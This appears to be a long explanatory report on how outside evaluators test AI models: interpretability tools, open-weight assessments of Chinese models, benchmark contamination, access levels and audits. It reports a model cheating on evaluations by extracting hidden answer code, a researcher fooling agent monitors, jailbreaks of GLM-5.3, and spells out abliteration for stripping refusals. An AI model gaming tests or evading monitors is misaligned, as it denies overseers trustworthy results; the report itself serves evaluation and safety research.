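In all of these experiments, researchers put the behaviour into the model, so they knew the right answer. This makes scoring possible, but the training may leave traces that a natural behaviour wouldn't. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give two small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. This produced 61 models, and they trained 96 more to imitate the answers of a model with a quirk.

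The results depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the quirks. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models but only 16.3% on the imitators. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the developer's normal training data, which is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise. Other studies of implanted behaviours may therefore overstate how well white-box tools work.

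The best results generally came from comparing the model with a reference, such as an earlier version without the quirk. An evaluator who receives only the finished model can't make that comparison. Szablewski and colleagues add that many of the most advanced models have no obvious reference.

Implanting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse than it is, because the training may damage the model. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that the models' written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original model's. They then retrained the models with a less damaging method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. It also worked better on the less damaged models in a sample of 19 from the Italian-food study, where its performance had a correlation of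 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. The other tools showed no such clear pattern in the Pando models. Nobody yet knows which of these two distortions is larger for the behaviours that evaluators care about.

### A test on behaviour that nobody implanted

One way around the problem is to study oddities that models already have. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method for this. An AI agent looks through a model's answers, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes.

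In one case, the names of a function's inputs caused Google's Gemma-3-27B to misread a line of code. The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 answers.

The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would substantially change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was 15 points or less. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, with or without an interpretability tool. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false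 one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

A natural-language autoencoder is a model that describes an activation in words. None of the three tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. The result was the same when Opus made predictions about a second model, Qwen3-8B.

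The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus was more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing, so its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but in a sample of 479 true claims, they stated that one caused the other in only three.

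This may explain why similar tools have done better on implanted behaviours. When a quirk comes from narrow training, an investigator can search the activations for a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt, where the investigator can already see it.

Some researchers say that interpretability tools are better at suggesting explanations than at testing them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, which had no access to the tool, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they are a reason to compare any new tool with a language model that guesses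 from a description of the behaviour.

The test leaves out some of the best white-box methods. None of the tools used gradients, and the predictors could only read activations, because steering would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. Anyone who can query a model could also make the edit and see what happens. Evaluators most need interpretability tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model recognised a test without writing that it had. The result is indirect evidence about those questions, but it gives little reason to trust the tools there.

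### What to ask for

A stronger investigator might get more out of white-box tools than the one in AuditBench did, and Sheshadri and colleagues themselves expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. But Karvonen and colleagues used much stronger models and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, and still found no gain. Zhong and colleagues let an AI agent try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and it beat the best gradient-based tool by only one or two points. Better agents will also write better black-box prompts, so progress in AI may not close the gap between white-box and black-box tools.

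The access an evaluator should ask for depends on the question. Permission to fine-tune the model is very useful for finding out whether a dangerous ability is really gone. Gradients can help show which parts of an input drive a decision, and an earlier version of the model makes it easier to see what training changed. The case for simply reading activations is weaker, particularly if the evaluator hasn't yet done a thorough black-box search. Deeper access may increase the risk of theft, and a developer can justify that risk more easily for a specific test than for a general inspection of the model's internals.

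All of these experiments used open-weight models, so the researchers could examine the internals, though not always the training data, without asking the developer.

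## What is still missing when a model's weights are public?

In 2026, the US government's testing centre at NIST used public weights to evaluate three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. With the weights, it could choose its own tests and run them without the developers' help. But the weights don't come with a list of the texts a model learned from, an account of how the developer trained it, or the results of the developer's own tests.

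### What NIST's centre could test

In April, the centre, then still called CAISI, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers and tested it on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It combined the scores using the same basic equation as NIST's mixed models. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance.

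CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the best American models. It also found that DeepSeek cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. The evaluation didn't cover safeguards, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also covers safeguards. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks, but level with the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

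CAISI then had GLM-5.2 work as an office agent and hid malicious instructions in its emails, calendar and documents. For each scenario, CAISI picked the most promising of 31 public attacks, and none succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) without mentioning a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

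These results describe the downloaded model. CAISI didn't test Z.ai's online service and warns that results there could differ, especially for security and safeguards. It also left the model's refusal training in place, so its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

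Public weights make it much easier to get second opinions, and others soon published their own results on GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry of Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

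Testing a model before its weights are public can be harder. In July, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, days before its weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

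### Did the model see the test questions?

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or their answers. It can happen by accident. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its 489 problems from popular public software projects, and the programmers' fixes are public too. A developer that trains a model on public code may include those fixes without noticing. Questions also spread through forums, translations and practice problems written by another model that has already seen them. A developer could also add test questions to the training data on purpose.

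An evaluator who has the training data can search it for test questions. One common method flags a question if any run of 13 consecutive words from it also appears in the data. A 40-word question contains 28 of these runs, but changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words breaks them all, so this method misses paraphrases. It can also raise false alarms. If one of the pharmacy's questions quotes a medicine's leaflet, the search may find the leaflet in the data even though the question and answer aren't there.

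Finding overlap between the test questions and the training data doesn't show how much it raised the model's score. The evaluator can compare the model's results on the overlapping questions with its results on the rest, but the overlapping ones may be easier. The most convincing check is to train a second model on the same data without the overlapping text, which requires the training code and a lot of computing power.

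If the training data aren't available, the evaluator can check whether the model has memorized the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in this way. The model was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public benchmark, and had to complete it. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for none of the problems in a benchmark published after the model. This is strong evidence that the model had been trained on many of the older problems. A model that can't complete the questions may still have been trained on paraphrases of them, or have memorized the answers without the exact wording of the questions.

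Another approach, membership inference, uses token probabilities, because models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar new text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a powerful version on models they had trained themselves, so they knew which texts were in each model's training data. In practical settings, the method scored a training text higher than a new one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also needs many comparison models trained on similar data, which an evaluator with only the finished weights doesn't have.

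A signal that is weak for a single question can be strong across a whole benchmark. Suppose the signal picks out the seen question from a pair of seen and unseen questions with probability 0.7. If the scores for both kinds follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 0.74 standard deviations apart. With 500 questions of each kind, the standard error of the difference is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 0.063 standard deviations. The gap is then nearly 12 standard errors, far too large to be chance. But this works only if the two sets differ only in whether the model has seen them. If the newer questions mention newer medicines, the model may assign them lower probability for that reason alone.

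CAISI took a simpler approach and included tests that aren't public. One is PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. These are the scores, in per cent, from its two evaluations:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74 | 44 |
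| GPT-5.4 mini | 73 | 41 |

The two Chinese models are close to the leaders on the public test and far behind on the private one, as we would expect if their training data were contaminated. But GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, so PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models, and the table doesn't show whether DeepSeek or Z.ai trained on SWE-bench. Either way, the public test is a poor guide to how these models will do on unfamiliar software work, which may be all a buyer needs to know. To measure contamination, an evaluator needs the training data, or new questions that closely match the old ones in subject and difficulty.

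### What the developer was trying to build

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot keeps recommending the more expensive of two identical painkillers. An evaluator with the weights can measure how often this happens and may find which parts of the input affect it. The weights don't show whether the developer wanted this. The training code might show that the model earned a higher reward whenever a customer bought something. Or the developer might have told its human raters to prefer well-known brands because it thought customers would trust those brands. To fix the problem, the developer would need to change the reward in the first case and the raters' instructions in the second.

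In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a closed model, flatter users. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that kept flattery in check. An outsider with the weights could have confirmed the flattery but would have had to guess why it happened.

Training records also help evaluators use the weights. With saved earlier versions of the model, evaluators can make the comparisons that worked best in the experiments with implanted quirks. If the records show that training rewarded the model for passing software tests, evaluators know to check whether it cheats on them.

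Code and instructions can't replace tests of the finished model, as Cen and Alur argue. Published code may differ from the code that produced the model, so an auditor would also want logs from the training run.

### The results a developer keeps to itself

Developers choose which of their own test results to publish, and this can mislead readers even if every number is correct. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one on 20 benchmarks, and each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points. If the developer publishes only its five best results, its model will appear to lead by about 2.4 points on average. Readers won't see the other 15 results, in which it trails by about 0.8 points on average.

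CAISI found a gap of this kind for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's own benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek may never have run the tests on which its model did badly, so the gap doesn't prove that it hid worse results.

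Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 from benchmarks for cybersecurity, agent hijacking or safeguards. It may not have run such tests, or it may have kept the results private. An auditor would want to know which, because releasing a model with a known weakness is a different problem from not testing for one.

A developer's unpublished negative results can save an auditor a lot of work. If the developer has tried 40 ways to get a dangerous recipe out of the model, an auditor who can see the list can skip those and try others. A record of safeguards that didn't work would show where to look for remaining weaknesses. Staff may also have noticed problems that no benchmark measured. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the scores and the early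 user trials looked good.

Published scores are also easier to interpret when the developer explains how it got them. Z.ai explains some of its methods in the model card *GLM-5.3*. For one set of 869 hacking tasks, it gave each model either two or six hours per task and calculated the time from the model's typical speed. At the 115 tokens per second it used for GLM-5.3, two hours allows about 828,000 tokens. A model half as fast would get half as many, so the ranking depends partly on speed. Z.ai also ran each task only once, so the results are weak evidence of how consistent the model is.

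### The model is only part of the product

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra filters because people who host the model themselves get it that way. If the pharmacy downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own computers, it will use something fairly close to what CAISI tested. A customer of Z.ai's website may get different instructions, filters and tools, none of which are in the weights.

Even running the same model requires decisions that depend on the developer's documentation. GLM-5.2 comes in a version that stores each weight in 16 bits and a smaller one that uses 8. CAISI tested the smaller one because, based on a listing on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to different models, it seemed to be the version Z.ai offers its own users. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published with the model. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, so an evaluator who had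 the weights but not that prompt would have underestimated the model.

A deployer also knows things that the model's developer doesn't. The pharmacy's records can show how many customers ask about blood thinners, how often a pharmacist corrects the chatbot and whether anyone reads the warnings. An evaluator needs this information to judge whether a failure that is rare in tests will also be rare among customers.

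### What researchers learned from open training data

A few developers publish much more than weights. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, releases the training data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo models. EleutherAI, which began as an online collective of volunteers, published a dataset called the Pile and several models trained on it.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues gave EleutherAI's models simple arithmetic problems and counted how often the numbers in each problem appeared in the Pile, the models' training data. The models did much better with common numbers. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. With only the weights, the researchers could have found that a model multiplied some numbers better than others,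 but they needed the training data to show that accuracy was related to how often those numbers appeared in it. This relationship suggests that a good average score didn't mean the model had learned a general method for arithmetic.

Open training data can also help evaluators trace a single mistake to its source. In 2025, the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches its models' training data for passages that match an answer word for word. If an Olmo model told a customer the wrong dose of a drug, an evaluator could look for a web page with the same error. A match wouldn't prove that the page caused the mistake, but the evaluator could train a model without the page and see whether the mistake disappeared.

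Fully open models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, so some findings may not carry over. For example, a larger model might handle rare numbers well. Before relying on a method for a model whose training data are secret, researchers can still test it on open models, where the right answer is known, as Hayes and colleagues did for membership inference.

### What developers disclose, and what NIST proposes

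Most developers disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Training data, computing power and the effects of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index measures whether companies publish information, not the quality of their data or models.

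A developer can publish a model's weights without disclosing details of its training data. NVIDIA offers GLM-5.2 through its own service and publishes a model card for it. The card lists the size of the training data, and the methods the developer used to collect and label them, as "Undisclosed".

In July 2026 NIST released a draft called *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*. It offers one template for datasets and another for models, each listing fields that NIST says a developer should or could fill in. The templates are meant to make documents from different developers easier to compare and to help organisations that lack the resources to design their own, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The draft also gives advice on common difficulties in writing such documents. NIST took comments until 16 September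 and plans to submit a later version to a standards organisation, which may revise it and could turn it into a voluntary standard.

A completed template would give an auditor a good starting point. If two developers describe their data under the same headings, the auditor can see what one left out and ask about it. A written statement about where the data came from also gives the auditor a claim to test.

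But an auditor can't search a description of a dataset for 13-word sequences from a test, and would still need the text itself or a developer willing to run the search. Since the templates are for public documents, developers are unlikely to use them to disclose trade secrets or embarrassing internal results. And because the standard would be voluntary, a developer could leave a field blank or write "Undisclosed", as in the card for GLM-5.2. Someone would also have to check that the completed fields are true.

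### A release that nobody can take back

Publishing data or test results may expose a developer's trade secrets or lead to copyright lawsuits. Publishing weights carries a different risk, which UK AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If a closed model helps criminals, its developer can quickly add a filter or switch the model off. Z.ai can publish a safer version of its open-weight model GLM-5.3, but it can't delete the copies already downloaded. UK AISI also points to the benefits of open weights, which let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw.

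Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. One technique, known as abliteration, is a relative of steering. The user compares a model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it accepts, and finds a direction **r**, scaled to length 1, that is associated with refusing. Subtracting that direction from the activations,

**h**′ = **h** − (**h** · **r**)**r**,

leaves a model that seldom refuses but otherwise works much as before. The user can make the change permanent by building it into the weights. CAISI didn't test such versions of GLM-5.2, although people who want to misuse the model have every reason to make one.

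They may not need to go that far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be more persuasive. However, GLM-5.2 complied with requests to build exploits in CAISI's tests, which makes the result plausible.

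Developers can make dangerous abilities harder to restore by removing the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, much more than models given safeguards only after their main training. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web.

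## How much access do outside evaluators receive?

An outside evaluator of a closed model gets whatever access the developer agrees to provide. One evaluator may get three working days, while another may get three weeks, several versions of the model and answers to a questionnaire about how the developer uses it. The contracts are usually private, so a customer who reads that a model has had an "independent evaluation" often can't tell how much access the evaluator had.

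### Levels of access, from AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper is about tests for dangerous abilities in the most advanced ("frontier") models.

Outside evaluators' access to a model ranges from none before release to full white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access. Either label is defensible because a developer can offer fine-tuning through an API without handing over the weights.

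Developers can give evaluators information about their training data, the set-up of the product, their own tests and their safeguards, and can disclose a little, a fair amount or nearly everything about each. For its own tests, the least a developer can offer is a yes-or-no statement. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller disclosure would include the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

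The amount of time evaluators get affects what they can do with the rest of their access. In three weeks or less, they can run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat runs that failed. Charnock and colleagues expect short evaluations to miss some dangers and to exaggerate others.

They combine the three into access levels:

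| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; earlier versions; a version without refusal training; the full chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the system picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' verdicts | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any goal; direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt and tools; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work and perform | Non-public tool configurations and model settings; detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data; scaffold design; full test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
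| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, releases that depend on the result, or cases where secure tools make deep access practical |

Suppose the company behind the pharmacy's chatbot hires an evaluator to find out whether the model could help someone make a poison. At AL1, the evaluator can turn off the filters, question a version that doesn't refuse, and read its reasoning. At AL2, the evaluator can also train the model on a few examples to see whether it is hiding the ability. At AL3, the evaluator can read transcripts of the company's own attempts to get the recipe from the model.

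AL1 therefore already gives evaluators far more access than an ordinary customer gets. Charnock and colleagues say it leaves too little time for new tests, which seems inconsistent with the 20 business days in their own table. They think developers could provide AL2 today. The experiments on open-weight models support the step to AL2 better than the step to AL3, because fine-tuning was very good at showing whether a dangerous ability was gone, while several tools for reading activations added little.

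### How long evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, though they give the figure as one week elsewhere in the paper. Evaluators' time with later models did not steadily increase. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures up to spring 2026, using an AI model for the research and checking some of its results. The last row below comes from the evaluator's own account, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

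| Model and release date | Evaluator | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access seven days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |
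| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 19 days from first access to final report |

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models got shorter, at least until February. The table includes only releases for which somebody published a figure, and many companies publish none, so it can't show what is typical.

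Short notice can prevent an evaluator from reaching a result. Apollo Research received one version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. It decided that the experiments it needed would take too long to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

### What they get to see

Evaluators who have the same amount of time may still have access to different information. In a study for UK AISI, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company. They had the full chain of thought for the three Claude models but not for GPT-5. If GPT-5 had noted in its reasoning that it was being tested but left this out of its answer, they would have had no direct way to see it.

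By June 2026 OpenAI was giving at least one evaluator more than that. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, a guide to running the model in OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR doesn't list fine-tuning, token probabilities or activations, so the model access was close to AL1 on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

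Even so, METR couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person needs. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting such attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these estimates as robust, and relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

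Some evaluators have also had access to companies' internal models and systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR began in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided its most capable internal models with their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. That spring, a METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The test required access to internal systems, so an evaluator with only an API couldn't have run it. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught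 the plan almost immediately, so current models would find such an attack very hard.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had used white-box access to a closed model, and of no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may have gone further.

### Why the version matters

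SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show how much a result depends on which version the developer supplies. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI supplied some versions with both refusal training and separate filters that block requests, others with only the refusal training, and one with neither.

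| Version | Refusals |
|---|---|
| No biological safeguards ("railfree") | 0% |
| First version with filters off | 2.1% |
| Updated version with filters off | 100% |
| Three versions with all safeguards on | 100% |

If SecureBio had received only the versions meant for the public, it would have seen a perfect record. In the first version with filters off, the model itself almost never refused, unlike earlier OpenAI models, so the filters were providing almost all the protection. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied the version that refused every time. The model's own refusals matter because attackers may get past a filter, and developers may switch filters off for trusted customers.

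A different test of GPT-6.2 Astra drew more attention. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the model could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12. If the runs were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three also gives a 95% lower bound on its success rate:

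*p*^12 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.78.

The model can therefore very probably break into this network at least three times in four. But the institute had turned off the safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance in public use, where safeguards are on. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

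UK AISI explains that testers commonly disable a model's filters to measure the most it can do. A government planning its defences needs to know what could happen if somebody steals the model, finds a way past its filters or receives a less restricted version. But a company deciding whether to give its staff the public version needs a test with the safeguards on.

An evaluator who checks safeguards also needs the exact configuration that the public will get, and doesn't always receive it in time. After UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own red teamers had confirmed that the new version blocked the serious attacks. UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but customers had to rely on the company's own account.

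### What auditors rarely see

These are mostly tests of models, but some risks come from the company. A developer might use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it, or store its weights carelessly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. Assessors can seldom tell from these exactly how the developer ran a test, whether the result applies elsewhere, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. The paper recommends letting auditors interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, as far as each audit requires.

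Developers who share private information usually do so through individual contracts and can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

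Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust an audit. These differ from Charnock and colleagues' AL1 to AL3, which describe the access an evaluator received. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might still not know whether the company uses a more dangerous one internally.

At AAL-1, the best of current practice, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more private information, checks more of it directly and looks at risks across the company. By AAL-4, the auditor can rule out that the company has deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. They don't consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

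Suppose a developer says it has never trained a model on customers' conversations with the pharmacy. An auditor who relies on the company might read its policy and ask the manager responsible. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would sample the training data and the logs. To rule out deception, the auditor would also need to be confident that the company hadn't kept a second dataset elsewhere, which is much harder to establish.

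A conclusion can also go out of date within days if the company changes the model, its filters or its tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the conditions under which it remains valid, and want automatic monitoring to detect when those conditions change. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a larger market for audits. The proposal should be examined carefully for that reason, but the gaps in access it describes match what evaluators report elsewhere.

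### Researchers with no agreement

Many researchers have no contract with a developer. A university team that wants to test a commercial chatbot opens an ordinary account and accepts the terms of service. The terms commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which red-teaming requires, and may forbid the automated queries that a large benchmark needs. The company may be unable to tell the team from real attackers and may close its accounts during the study. In the United States, the team may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers, because lawyers have long disputed how it applies to people who break a website's terms.

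Any danger these researchers find has already reached the public, and the evidence they can collect is weaker too. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits can keep the sample too small for firm conclusions.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes one for AI research, with a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, the company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report problems responsibly. In the technical part, it promises not to suspend their accounts for the research, which the legal part alone wouldn't prevent.

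Brundage and colleagues recommend that lawmakers and developers adopt safe harbours that protect only researchers who follow established good practice. This condition is meant to keep criminals who claim to be researchers, and careless researchers who cause harm, from escaping liability. Brundage and colleagues still listed adoption as a next step in January 2026, which suggests that safe harbours weren't yet standard in the industry, so a researcher needs to check what each company's terms protect. A promise that covers flaws in a company's website, for example, may not cover getting its chatbot to give dangerous advice.

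### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

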